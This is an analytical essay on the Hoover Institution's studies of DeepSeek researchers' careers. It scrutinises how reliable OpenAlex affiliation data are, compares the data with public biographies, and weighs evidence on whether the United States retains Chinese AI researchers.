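# The Hoover Institution's 2025 Report on DeepSeek's Researchers

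## What the report studied and what it found

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund. By 2023, according to IBM's *DeepSeek*, the fund's AI research had become big enough to justify a separate laboratory, with the fund as its main investor. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, and in January 2025 it released R1, a refinement of V3 that works through a problem in many written steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time. DeepSeek's app went to the top of Apple's App Store in the United States, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day. Part of the alarm was about cost, because DeepSeek's own figures implied that training V3 had cost less than $6 million. Gregory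 C. Allen told a House subcommittee in April 2025 that this sum covered only the final, successful run.

Most of the argument that followed was about chips, data and money, but *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) examined the people who built the models. It traced the careers of the researchers named on five DeepSeek papers to find out where they had learned their skills and how much the United States had contributed. Amy Zegart is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research institution at Stanford University, and Emerson Johnston was then a master's student in international policy at Stanford. Hoover published the white paper on April 21, 2025, through its Technology Policy Accelerator, which Zegart directs, in collaboration with Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). People often misname it "A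 Deep Dive", probably because a House hearing two weeks earlier was titled "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive".

### From five papers to 201 careers

DeepSeek posted the five papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2024 and January 2025. *DeepSeek LLM* described its early general-purpose models. *DeepSeek-V2* introduced a larger model with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the network for any given piece of text, and *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* adapted that model to programming. The last two papers presented V3 and R1. Zegart and Johnston mistakenly call these five the whole of DeepSeek's openly available research. The company had by then also published papers on mathematical reasoning and on models that interpret images. They studied the people behind DeepSeek's main language models and one coding model.

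DeepSeek credits many of its staff as authors, so the author lists are long. The V3 paper lists 197 people, 47 of whom did only data annotation (labeling the examples from which a model learns) or business and compliance work. The coding paper lists just 39. The PDF and the arXiv listing for R1 differed on a few names, and Zegart and Johnston included everyone named in either. They counted 223 people across the five papers. By their count, 31 appear on all five, 50 on four, 64 on three, 55 on two and 22 on one, but these figures add up to 222, one short of their total.

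The report calls the 31 people who appear on all five papers the Key Team. The coding paper has the shortest author list, with 39 names, so the Key Team can only include people on that list and makes up about four-fifths of it. An engineer who shaped V2, V3 and R1 but had no part in the coding model does not qualify. Nearly all of the 31 worked in research and engineering, so the group is a real technical core, though other criteria could have produced a different one.

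To trace the researchers' careers, Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex in February 2025. OpenAlex is a free catalogue of research papers run by the nonprofit OurResearch. It held about 209 million works when its founding paper, *OpenAlex* (2022), appeared, and a later description, *OpenAlex* (2025), puts the number at 271.3 million. The catalogue is too large to compile by hand, so software collects records from sources such as Crossref, PubMed and university repositories, and extracts the authors and their listed institutions from each one. According to *Authorship object*, a page of OpenAlex's technical documentation, the system keeps each affiliation as it appeared on the paper and links it to an entry in a standard list of institutions. It also groups the names on different papers into single author profiles. Each profile gives a rough career history, listing the author's institutions with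 years for each. OpenAlex's *Authors Overview* defines these as the publication years in which the system found the author there.

The 2025 report's findings about training and mobility all rest on affiliations, the institutions named beside authors on papers. An affiliation is evidence of a link between an author and an institution, but it doesn't show whether the author was a student, a professor or a summer visitor. It is also dated by year of publication, not by when the author arrived or left. The method can therefore understate time abroad or miss it entirely, even when every record belongs to the right person. Someone who spent five years on a doctorate in Texas but published in only one of them would be recorded as spending one year in the United States. Someone who took a degree in London, published nothing there and then went to work in Beijing would appear to have spent their whole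 career in China.

OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of the 223 authors (Zegart and Johnston say that 11 were missing, although the subtraction gives 12). Ten of the 211 profiles listed no institution, which left 201 people with known affiliations. Zegart and Johnston then wrote scripts that put each person's affiliations in order by year and matched each one to a country, producing a route for each person. The route for Daya Guo, a member of the Key Team and a core contributor to R1, runs from China to the United Kingdom, back to China, to the United States, to the United Kingdom again and then back to China. His affiliations along the way included Microsoft Research in Britain and Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. Each step in a route marks a change in the affiliation listed on a person's papers, which doesn't necessarily mean that the person moved.

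### Where the 201 had been

The main finding is that 111 of the 201 researchers with known affiliations, or 55 percent, had only Chinese affiliations. Another 22 had no known affiliations. Zegart and Johnston think the missing data matter very little, since the ten researchers with empty profiles had published only 4.4 papers each on average and were probably junior. If all 22 were China-only researchers, the share would rise to 60 percent of the 223; if none were, it would fall to just under 50 percent. Junior staff at a Chinese company seem more likely than not to have stayed in China, so the missing data probably don't undermine the finding.

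The wording around the number is a bigger problem. Zegart and Johnston write that the 111 trained exclusively at Chinese institutions. They go further in Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), a short brief published in May, where they write that more than half "never left China for schooling or work". The affiliation data show only that OpenAlex had no record of the 111 publishing from an address outside China, which doesn't establish where they studied or worked.

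Of the 201 researchers, 197 (98 percent) had a Chinese affiliation at some point. The four exceptions had links to Intel in Britain, the University of Mainz, the National University of Singapore and Purdue University in Indiana. This is the least surprising finding, since all 201 had written papers for a Chinese company.

Zegart and Johnston place 171 of the researchers in China in 2025, 15 in the United States, and the other 15 across nine countries and territories, including Australia and Panama. These "current" locations are probably based on each author's last known institution in OpenAlex, which OpenAlex's *Author object* defines as the one on the author's most recent work. Someone who stopped publishing in 2019 would therefore still be listed at the institution on their last paper. Even allowing for this, it is odd to find 15 DeepSeek authors in the United States, especially when their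 institutions include Boston Children's Hospital and a Florida health company. Some of these records may belong to other people with the same names.

Zegart and Johnston also looked at which institutions had produced the researchers. Across all years, the researchers had links to 499 institutions, 368 of them Chinese, and most were universities or research institutes. Zegart and Johnston call the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a very large state research organization, the "strategic center of gravity", but it ranks first only if its 153 subsidiary institutes and laboratories are included, which brings its total to 53 researchers. Only 18 had a direct affiliation with the Academy, compared with 20 at Peking University and 16 at Tsinghua. Including the subsidiaries is reasonable for measuring how much of the talent passed through one organization's network, but the larger total is weaker evidence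 that anybody at the center of that network was directing the flow.

OpenAlex had affiliations for 28 of the Key Team's 31 members. Half of those 28 had been at an institution outside China, compared with 45 percent of the whole group, and eight (29 percent) had an American affiliation, compared with 24 percent. With only 28 people, these differences mean little, and there is no sign that the Key Team was more homegrown or more foreign-trained than the group as a whole.

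### The 49 with an American affiliation

Forty-nine of the 201 researchers were US-affiliated, with at least one American affiliation, past or present. Their ties to the country look brief. Thirty-one had one year of US affiliation, nine had two to four years, and nine had five or more. They were linked to 65 institutions in 26 states, and no institution had more than three of them. Zegart and Johnston make the good point that, with the researchers so dispersed, no American university could see how large the overall flow was.

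The most common route, taken by 19 people, went from China to the United States (and sometimes elsewhere) and back to China. Eleven started with an American affiliation and ended in China. Seven went from China to the United States and stayed there. Six moved back and forth between the two countries, and four of them were most recently at an American institution. Two started in the United States, went elsewhere and returned. The few others took longer routes, such as one from Taiwan through China and Australia to the United States.

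On the Hoover web page for the report, Johnston and Zegart summarize these findings by saying that nearly 70 percent of the US-affiliated researchers now work in China. That is consistent with subtracting the 15 who have a current American affiliation from the 49, which leaves 34, or 69 percent.

Johnston and Zegart also write on that page that 63 percent of the group, or 31 people, spent just one year in the United States before returning to China. This does not fit the affiliation figures. Only three of the nine long-stayers still had an American affiliation in 2025, so the other 12 people with a current American affiliation must have had shorter stays. At most nine of those 12 can come from the group with two to four years, so at least three of the 31 had not returned to China.

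Three of the nine long-stayers remained in the United States (33 percent), as did 12 of the other 40 (30 percent). These figures don't support the idea that people who stay longer are more likely to settle, but a group of nine is too small to rule it out.

The report focuses on departures from the United States, but researchers with an American affiliation ended up in China about as often as those with any foreign affiliation. Of the 201 researchers, 90 had some affiliation outside China. The other 111 had only Chinese affiliations and were all in China by definition, so the remaining 60 of the 171 people in China must have come from the 90. That is two-thirds of the researchers with a foreign affiliation.

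### A Chinese pipeline and an American launchpad

The first part of Zegart and Johnston's two-part argument is that China no longer needs foreign universities to produce people who can build the best models. DeepSeek matched leading American models with a few hundred credited contributors, most of whom had no visible training outside China. Zegart and Johnston argue that researchers with American experience do not account for this result, because they were a minority of both the whole group and the Key Team (eight of the 28 with known affiliations), and because China-only researchers co-wrote the same papers. They reason that if one company can staff a frontier project this way, others can too, and that an American policy of withholding things, mainly chips, does not reduce this capacity. On the Hoover page, they call the talent pipeline "increasingly self-sufficient".

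The 49 researchers who had been in American laboratories were among the most accomplished in the group, at least by citation counts. The United States did not keep them, and even most of the nine who had stayed for five years or more left. Zegart and Johnston conclude that Americans have been wrong to assume that the best researchers will want to come and then stay. For these researchers the country was "a launchpad, not a destination", and a competitor now benefits from what they learned there.

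The report argues that China can develop capable AI researchers without foreign training, and that the United States lost out by not keeping the DeepSeek researchers it trained. Both claims are arguable, but the data seem to support the first better. It requires only a large number of capable researchers who never trained abroad, and many would remain even after a generous correction for unrecorded foreign study. But the claims are in tension. The more self-sufficient the Chinese pipeline is, the less DeepSeek owed to its American-trained minority, and the less the United States would have gained by keeping them. Zegart and Johnston cite the 49 researchers with American affiliations as evidence that American institutions played a limited role, then a few pages later describe American research as a powerful incubator for China's AI leadership. Reconciling these views requires knowing how much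 the 49 contributed to the models, which their affiliations don't show.

The report's language of strategy is harder to defend. Zegart and Johnston describe the route from China to the United States and back as a "state-aligned" model, and the Key Team's time abroad as a form of strategic national investment. They rightly concede that intent is difficult to determine from affiliation data alone. A researcher might move because of a government scholarship, a better job offer, a visa refusal or a sick parent, and OpenAlex would show the same change of affiliation in each case. The report has no interviews or funding records that could distinguish these reasons. The phrase "one-way knowledge transfer" is also hard to defend, since six of the 49 moved in both directions and 15 had a current American affiliation.

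### The 2026 update

DeepSeek published two more major papers, on V3.2 in December 2025 and on V4 in April 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes V4 as the company's most significant update since the release that shook the markets. In *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, published in June 2026, Johnston and Zegart added both papers to the original five. They also applied a stricter criterion for inclusion, but the pool still grew from 223 people to 356.

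| | 2025 report | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| China-only researchers | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| US-affiliated researchers | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Five or more years in the United States | 9 | 13 |
| China-only members of the Key Team | 14 of 28 | 10 of 31 |

The Hoover Institution says the update confirms its 2025 findings and sharpens most of them. The first claim is fair, because the China-only share was nearly the same in a pool more than 50% larger, and the drop of 1.7 percentage points amounts to about five people. Johnston and Zegart also report that most of the 13 long-stayers returned and that length of stay did not predict who remained, which agrees with what the earlier figures imply.

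It is less clear what sharpened. The China-only share fell a little and the US-affiliated share rose by five or six points, and neither change makes the Chinese pipeline look more self-sufficient. The new rule about who counts may explain some of this, since it can shift both shares even if no researcher has moved. If it mostly cut people in supporting roles, who are probably less likely than the engineers to have published from an American university, the China-only share would fall and the US-affiliated share would rise. Johnston and Zegart compare against 55.2 percent, which was calculated under the old rule. To separate the rule's effect from any real change in the researchers, they would have to recount the first five papers under the new rule.

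The affiliation data also became less complete. The share of authors without known affiliations rose from 10 percent to 24 percent, or 85 people, perhaps because many of the newcomers are young and had published little before DeepSeek hired them. The China-only share would be 65 percent if all 85 were China-only researchers and 41 percent if none were. The claim that more than half were China-only is therefore less secure in 2026 than it was in 2025, although the higher end of that range is more plausible.

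Hoover also reports that 70.3 percent of "internationally mobile contributors" ended up in China, but this figure is hard to interpret because Hoover's summary does not define the group. Johnston and Zegart must have used a narrower group than the 126 people with known affiliations who are not China-only, since no whole number of people out of 126 comes to 70.3 percent. The nearest equivalent from 2025 is the 60 out of 90 above, or 67 percent, which is also a majority.

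In 2026 Johnston and Zegart also separated the two parts of their argument. The retention problem is that researchers trained at American institutions later leave, and the independence problem is that China produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. The separation helps because the two claims no longer have to support each other, and a country could solve the retention problem while still facing the independence problem.

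The update's figures for the Key Team are odd. Hoover reports that the team "held steady" at 31 members, who now appear on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven must have been on the first five, so if the definition is the same, these are the same 31 people. At least 14 of them were China-only researchers in 2025, but only ten were in 2026. If the team is unchanged, the new inclusion rule cannot explain the drop. Either four or more members published from a foreign address within about sixteen months, while also working on DeepSeek's models, or OpenAlex changed which papers it attributes to them.

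## Whether the career records describe the right people

Both studies of DeepSeek's researchers depend on OpenAlex's attributions of papers to people. OpenAlex uses software to make these attributions, and they often change because its developers keep revising the software. If the software credits an engineer in Beijing with the papers of a chemist in Ohio who has the same name, the engineer's record will wrongly show a stay in the United States.

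### How software matches papers to people

Most papers print an author's name without anything that identifies the person. OpenAlex's *Disambiguation* lists six signals that its model uses to determine whether two papers have the same author: similar names, shared co-authors, shared institutions, related topics, citations between the papers, and ORCIDs, which are identifiers that researchers register for and attach to their own work. The model sometimes splits one person's papers across several profiles or merges several people's papers into one.

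Merged profiles are the bigger worry for a study of careers. OpenAlex computes a profile's affiliations and citation counts from the papers in it, so a merged profile gives one person the employers and citations of several. OpenAlex acknowledges that its model can merge authors even if they have different ORCIDs, when their names, institutions and co-authors look similar enough.

Chinese names are especially hard to match. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (She, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Han Chinese use about 2,000 family names, but the 100 most common cover around 87 percent of the population. Chinese names also rarely include a middle name or initial. International papers usually print them in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, without the characters that would tell many namesakes apart. For example, 王伟, 王威 and 王维 are different names,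 but all three become "Wang Wei". The computer science bibliography dblp numbers people who share a name, and lists one DeepSeek employee as *Tao Wang 0189*.

Some of DeepSeek's authors are listed with only an initial and a surname. One of the nine long-stayers in the 2025 report is "B. Zhang", whom Zegart and Johnston describe as having ties to the University of Southern California from 2007 to 2022 before returning to Peking University. An initial and a very common surname are weak evidence that this is one person's career, though it could be.

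### How often OpenAlex is wrong

The most detailed recent test is in Porter's *What It Costs to Trust a Source* (2026), which compared OpenAlex with the publication records that 30 research institutions keep for their own staff. The institutions had confirmed 50.4 percent of the papers that OpenAlex attributed to their researchers, against 69.6 percent for a rival catalogue called Dimensions. An unconfirmed paper may still be correctly attributed, since the institution may not have recorded it yet. Porter's second test avoids this problem by using about 177,000 author records for which the researcher's own ORCID list agreed exactly with Dimensions. OpenAlex credited 39 percent of them with too many papers and 23 percent with too few. Porter also found 137,947 OpenAlex profiles that each listed more than 40 institutions, too many for any ordinary career.

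Porter works for Digital Science, which makes Dimensions, and so has an interest in the result. The sample was almost entirely from English-speaking countries, so it gives no error rate for Chinese researchers.

Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, studied 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They measured precision, the share of the papers in a profile that belong to the person, and judged it "not high" across the regions. They attribute this to the difficulty of separating scholars with identical names. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports an extreme case, an OpenAlex profile for one "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications.

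In *Evaluating authorship disambiguation quality through anomaly analysis on researchers' career transition*, Zhou and Sun (2024) looked for implausible careers. The last author on a biomedical paper is usually the head of the laboratory, yet about 62 percent of the 5.8 million authors they studied published their first paper as last author in the same year as their first paper of any kind. Zhou and Sun attribute much of this to poor matching of papers to authors. The more likely error seems to be splitting one person's papers across profiles, since a separate profile containing a senior scientist's later papers would show the same pattern.

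Other evidence is more reassuring. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which OpenAlex scored about 0.82 on F1, a combined measure of precision and completeness with a maximum of 1. The same study checked 100 authors by hand and found that the records of 96 contained only their own papers. But it had done extra matching, and its sample came from machine learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, when fewer Chinese researchers attended. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* also concludes that matching errors had little effect on its overall results. This is plausible for a study of whole fields, but such errors could matter much more in a study of 201 people, nearly all with Chinese names. Porter points out that merging is a systematic error concentrated on common names, so it doesn't average out as random errors do.

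OpenAlex also had matching errors in the months before Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025. In October 2024 Priem (2024), in *recent bugs in name disambiguation*, told users that a new link to ORCID had introduced errors that were relatively rare but spread through the system. He expected a rewrite to fix them in January 2025. Later in October, Demes (2024), in *Author profiles update*, reported that OpenAlex had already removed at least five million wrong links between names and profiles, so Zegart and Johnston may have avoided the worst of the errors.

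The Hoover report may also have introduced errors. It doesn't explain how each DeepSeek author was linked to a profile, and it says that some authors had no profile. The missing profiles are odd, because OpenAlex normally gives every author on every paper an identifier. Hoover's team may have searched for people by name instead of following the links from DeepSeek's papers, which would explain the gaps. If so, they could have picked up a namesake's profile even where OpenAlex had made no mistake.

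The 2025 report discusses missing affiliations but not merged profiles. Hoover's summary of the 2026 update doesn't mention merged profiles either, and no published critic seems to have raised the problem. The career records can be checked against public biographies. Moed and Halevi (2012) recommended this kind of check in *A Bibliometric Approach to Tracking International Scientific Migration*, where they advised combining affiliation data with CVs or surveys. They expected error rates to differ substantially between Asian and Western countries.

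### Six careers checked against biographies

The best source of biographies is *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* (2025), a study by Ryan M. Allen, a specialist in international education at Soka University of America. Allen searched personal sites, LinkedIn, Google Scholar and similar pages for 31 DeepSeek researchers, mostly core contributors, and found where 22 of them had studied. This group overlaps with the Key Team but is not the same. An earlier version, College Towns' *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, lists the results person by person.

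| Researcher | Foreign career in the 2025 report | Education in public biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Wenfeng Liang | Repeated moves between China and the United States | Bachelor's and master's, Zhejiang University |
| Zhenda Xie | Eight years at UCLA and Optica | Bachelor's, University of Science and Technology of China, 2018; doctorate, Tsinghua, 2023 |
| Peiyi Wang | Boston College; stayed in the United States | Doctorate, Peking University |
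| Daya Guo | Microsoft Research in Britain; Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute | Bachelor's and doctorate, Sun Yat-sen University |
| Qihao Zhu | Carnegie Mellon; Singapore | Doctorate, Peking University |
| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Bachelor's, Beihang University; doctorate, Tsinghua, 2024 |

Xie's record is almost certainly wrong. His own page, *Zhenda Xie 解振达*, lists the degrees above and an internship at Microsoft Research Asia from 2018 to 2023. Eight years of American affiliation up to 2025 would have had to begin by 2018 and overlap with his entire doctorate in Beijing. Optica is a scientific society for optics, and dblp lists a 2023 paper on sending quantum encryption keys by drone among Xie's papers on computer vision. The most likely explanation is that his record has been mixed up with that of a physicist with the same name, and dblp seems to contain the same mistake.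 One of the report's nine long-stayers therefore probably never lived in the United States.

Peiyi Wang's record is nearly as hard to believe. College Towns lists Wang as a core contributor to R1, but the report places Wang at Boston College in the year DeepSeek released R1. Zhihong Shao's page, *Zhihong Shao 邵智宏*, lists a paper by Wang, Shao, Zhifang Sui and others on checking mathematical reasoning step by step. Sui is a Peking University professor whom Allen names as an adviser to members of the DeepSeek team. This co-authorship fits a Peking University student much better than someone who had emigrated to Boston.

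Liang is DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, and all his known education was at Zhejiang. Even many business trips to the United States wouldn't have given him academic affiliations there, and his biographies would probably mention a series of American research posts.

The other three are less clear. Guo's doctorate was a joint program with Microsoft Research Asia, so the British entry may come from software that attached "Microsoft Research" to the wrong country, which would be a different error from a merged profile. None of the three biographies supports a long stay abroad, but Zhu and Shao could have made short visits to American universities that their biographies leave out. labindex's *Zhihong Shao (邵智宏)*, a secondary directory, dates Shao's doctorate to 2019–2024, which leaves time for a few months in Michigan. College Towns notes that Zijun Liu, a Tsinghua doctoral student who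 worked on R1, was also a visiting student at Stanford, so such visits do happen.

All six are among the Key Team's eight US-affiliated members. If all six American records are wrong, only two of the 28 Key Team members with known affiliations had a US affiliation. The team would then look far more homegrown than Zegart and Johnston reported.

Mistakes also appear outside this group of six. The report lists Ruoyu Zhang as starting in the United States and later moving to China, but College Towns lists a bachelor's and a master's from Peking University. The report connects Junxiao Song to South Korea, but his former supervisor's page, *Junxiao Song*, records a doctorate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The error about Song may not change the totals. Zegart and Johnston treat Hong Kong separately from China when they describe career routes, so he might not count as a China-only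 researcher anyway.

The report's list of 65 American institutions also suggests that some of the career records may be wrong. About a dozen are hospitals, drug companies or other medical organizations, including Pfizer, Amgen and the MD Anderson Cancer Center. That is a lot for a group of 49 people, even though some AI researchers work in medicine. The list also includes Zero to Three, a nonprofit concerned with infants and toddlers, and FuelCell Energy. The strangest entries are ORCID, which issues the researcher identifiers, and Creative Commons, which writes copyright licenses. Software probably misread an identifier and a license notice as the names of employers.

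### How much the errors could change the main finding

Adding someone else's papers to a researcher's profile can add countries to their career record but can't remove any. This error can therefore make researchers look more mobile than they are, and it can only lower the China-only share. Of the 201 researchers with known affiliations, 111, or 55 percent, were recorded as China-only. If half of the other 90 were really China-only researchers with someone else's foreign papers attached, the total would rise to 156, or about 78 percent.

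Nobody knows whether half is a realistic figure. The researchers in the table are not a random sample. They are prominent enough to have public biographies, and Zegart and Johnston chose several of them as examples of international careers. The error rate for their records therefore should not be applied to the other 84.

The career records also miss some time abroad, because OpenAlex does not record foreign study that produced no papers. Splitting can hide time abroad too, if a person's foreign papers end up in a separate profile. Porter found that OpenAlex had split 35.1 percent of the researchers it could match. *The many faces of mobility* (2018) used a different matching algorithm and warns that the algorithm tended to split East Asian authors and so understated how much they moved. If Zegart and Johnston sometimes chose the wrong profile altogether, they could have missed real foreign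 study as easily as they recorded foreign study that never happened.

The two kinds of error partly cancel out. Let *x* be the number of people whose foreign careers are false and *y* the number of apparent China-only researchers who did study or work abroad. The corrected China-only share is (111 + *x* − *y*) / 201, which stays above half as long as *y* exceeds *x* by no more than ten. The majority would therefore end at *y* = 11 if no foreign careers are false, and at *y* = 56 if 45 are.

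Allen's results suggest that the correction should probably be upward. Of the 22 people whose education he found, 20 had degrees only from universities in mainland China or Hong Kong. The exceptions were Zizheng Pan, who has a doctorate from Monash University in Australia, and Xingchao Liu, who has one from the University of Texas at Austin. The sample is small and overrepresents core contributors with an online presence, and a list of degrees omits most visits. But such a list records education directly, so it would include an overseas degree that produced no papers.

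Allen also looked up 13 of the researchers' academic advisers, expecting most to have trained in the West, but eight had only Chinese degrees. This is some of the best evidence for the self-sufficiency that Zegart and Johnston describe, and it doesn't depend on OpenAlex.

### Whether the team was inexperienced

Zegart and Johnston also use OpenAlex to argue that DeepSeek's researchers were "not so green after all". On the report's web page, they describe the Key Team's average of more than 1,500 citations as "debunking" the story of an inexperienced team. They compare DeepSeek's researchers with the 265 people listed on the system card for OpenAI's o1, a document describing the model's capabilities and risks.

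| Group | Average citations | Median citations | Median h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| All DeepSeek authors | 1,059 | 249 | 7 |
| DeepSeek Key Team | 1,554 | 501 | 10 |
| OpenAI o1 authors | 4,403 | 338 | 6 |

(An h-index of 7 means that a person has seven papers with at least seven citations each.)

On the two full lists, the typical OpenAI author had more citations than the typical DeepSeek author, and the OpenAI average was about four times as high. DeepSeek's median h-index was one point higher. The Key Team had a higher median than the OpenAI list, but it is a selected core, while the OpenAI list includes everyone. A fair comparison would need a similar core from OpenAI.

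Merged profiles make the problem worse because they add citations as well as countries. A merged profile is more likely both to include an American affiliation and to have a high citation count, so merging would make American experience look linked to academic success even if it were not. This may explain the median of 565 citations that Zegart and Johnston report for US-affiliated researchers, which is more than double the figure for the whole group. The 80 US-affiliated researchers in the 2026 update average 4,108 citations, and merged profiles may have inflated that figure too.

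Another reason the 2026 citation figures are a poor guide to experience is that they partly measure DeepSeek's success. Hoover reports that the median citation count for the full pool rose from 249 to 681, and that the Key Team's rose from roughly 700 to 1,200 (although the 2025 report had put it at 501). Hoover acknowledges that part of the rise reflects how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. Everyone listed on a famous paper gets its citations, including someone who had never published before. Supporting the argument requires a measure of what people had done before they contributed to DeepSeek's success.

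Liang gave a different account in an interview that Allen quotes, saying that nobody on the team behind V2 had returned from overseas and that "they are all local". He added that the top 50 experts might not be in China, but that perhaps the company could train such people itself. Zegart and Johnston's data contradict his claim about the V2 team, since every member of the Key Team co-wrote the V2 paper and half of those with known affiliations had supposedly been at a foreign institution. Liang had an obvious interest in presenting DeepSeek as a national success, but the biographies fit his account better than the OpenAlex profiles do.

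Zegart and Johnston are still right to reject the idea that DeepSeek's core researchers were untested. Xie finished his doctorate only in 2023, but by then he had spent five years as an intern at one of the best-known industrial laboratories in Asia and had published at major computer vision conferences. Shao finished in 2024. Researchers like these were early in their careers, but they had already done serious research. Zegart and Johnston also make the stronger suggestion that many of the core researchers were more academically established than their counterparts at OpenAI, but that doesn't follow from the figures.

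### The choice of papers

The papers that Zegart and Johnston overlooked also affect who is on the Key Team. The bibliography page *Zhenda Xie* lists four papers on image models that predate their report: Janus, JanusFlow, DeepSeek-VL2 and Janus-Pro. Another overlooked paper, DeepSeekMath, introduced the training method GRPO, which the company later used for R1. Song, whose former supervisor says he proposed GRPO, is on the Key Team, but anyone who worked on the method and isn't named on all five chosen papers is not.

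The omission probably makes little difference to the full pool. Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* counts 391 authors on 27 DeepSeek technical papers, while Johnston and Zegart found 356 on seven. The two counts may use different rules, but the seven papers seem to include most of the people. The omission could affect the Key Team much more, because adding the image models would have removed any language specialist who didn't work on them.

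## Whether the United States is losing its AI researchers

Even if the career records in the 2025 report are all correct, they do not show how many of the Chinese researchers who train in America go home. Zegart and Johnston treat DeepSeek's staff as evidence that the United States is losing its talent, which could mean either that foreign researchers in the country are leaving or that fewer are coming. Evidence from outside DeepSeek suggests that retention is still strong, though perhaps slipping among newer researchers, and that the bigger change is in how many Chinese researchers never leave China.

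### What a list of DeepSeek authors can show

The 2025 report's main evidence on retention is that nearly 70 percent of the 49 US-affiliated researchers now work in China. A selection effect distorts this figure, because the sample includes only people who wrote a paper for a Chinese company, and nearly everyone who does that lives in China. A Chinese graduate of Stanford who took a job at Google had almost no chance of being included.

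The finding that 70 percent of the US-trained researchers in the DeepSeek sample are in China is compatible with a very low return rate. Suppose that only ten Chinese researchers return to China for every 87 who stay in the United States, and that a returnee is 20 times as likely as a stayer to have worked on a DeepSeek paper. The sample would then contain 200 returnees for every 87 stayers, which puts 70 percent of its US-trained members in China. The real ratio is probably much higher than 20, since hardly anybody with an American job writes papers for DeepSeek.

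The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race*, published in March 2026, examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing, design and leadership staff, and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. That is about 72 people, most of whom presumably live in the United States, compared with 49 DeepSeek authors with an American affiliation. An analyst in Beijing could make the same mistake in reverse by citing them as evidence that Chinese universities are a launchpad for American AI and that almost nobody comes home.

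According to the DeepSeek data, as many as 49 people with some American experience worked on the company's models. The data don't give a return rate, because that would require a sample of people who were in the United States, whatever they did next.

### How many stay

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, used a sample of this kind from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a dataset that the Paulson Institute published in 2020 and Sheehan helped build. The tracker covered 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference that accepts about a fifth of submissions. It used the country of a person's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. By that measure, 100 of the 675 were Chinese researchers at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of them were still at one, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and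 three were elsewhere.

A survey of Chinese employers could have found only the ten who returned, so it would have put the return rate at 100 percent. Two of those ten founded startups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders is Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 started Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. A low return rate doesn't guarantee a small loss, because losing one researcher like Yang may matter more than keeping several others.

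With only 100 people in the sample, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 79 to 92 percent for the share who stayed. The sample also comes from one very selective conference and includes only people who were already working or studying in the United States in 2019, so it leaves out anyone who had gone home before then. By 2025, 40 of the 87 stayers were professors and 41 worked for companies. People with careers like these have more reason to stay than someone who has just graduated, so the result is weak evidence of what students who arrived in 2023 will do.

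Official statistics cover far more people and support the same conclusion. The National Science Board's *STEM Talent* (2026) gives stay rates for people who held temporary visas when they earned American doctorates in science and engineering. Among Chinese citizens, 83 percent of those who graduated between 2017 and 2019 were living in the United States in February 2023, as were 85 percent of those who graduated between 2012 and 2014. The averages for all nationalities were 73 percent for the later graduates and 68 percent for the earlier ones. These figures cover every science from agriculture to psychology, and there is no separate figure for Chinese computer scientists. They also predate DeepSeek's success.

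The United States can keep the great majority of its Chinese doctoral graduates and still supply a Chinese company with American-trained staff. The 2017–2019 graduates include about 15,850 Chinese citizens, and the 17 percent who left come to roughly 2,700 people. Not all of them went to China, and most were not in AI, but DeepSeek needed only a few dozen.

Many of DeepSeek's US-affiliated researchers may never have been candidates for retention in the usual sense. Most were affiliated with a US institution for only one year, and some were probably visiting students who went home when their visits ended. The doctoral statistics exclude visiting students.

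Some signs suggest that retention is weakening. The share of new Chinese doctoral graduates who planned to stay fell from 82.7 percent in 2012–2015 to 78.7 percent in 2020–2023, according to the National Science Board, although the share with a definite job or postdoctoral position in the United States rose from 49.4 to 60.1 percent. The clearest sign comes from The Economist's analysis of NeurIPS authors, which found that among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. This analysis covers degrees from every foreign country, and it may exaggerate the change if researchers at American companies now publish less. But it is much better evidence for the retention claim than anything in the DeepSeek data. It is also compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's result, because a settled group can stay while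 newer graduates return more often.

### Whether length of stay matters

The Hoover Institution's claim that length of stay did not predict who returned rests on just 13 researchers who stayed long-term. If true, it would matter because even people with deep roots in America would be no easier to keep than short-term visitors.

Thirteen long-stayers are too few to support the claim. If nine of them had returned, or 69 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the return rate would run from about 42 to 87 percent. If long-stayers really returned 50 percent of the time and the other 67 US-affiliated researchers 70 percent of the time, a comparison of the two groups would detect the difference about one time in four at best. Errors like the one in Zhenda Xie's career record weaken the evidence further.

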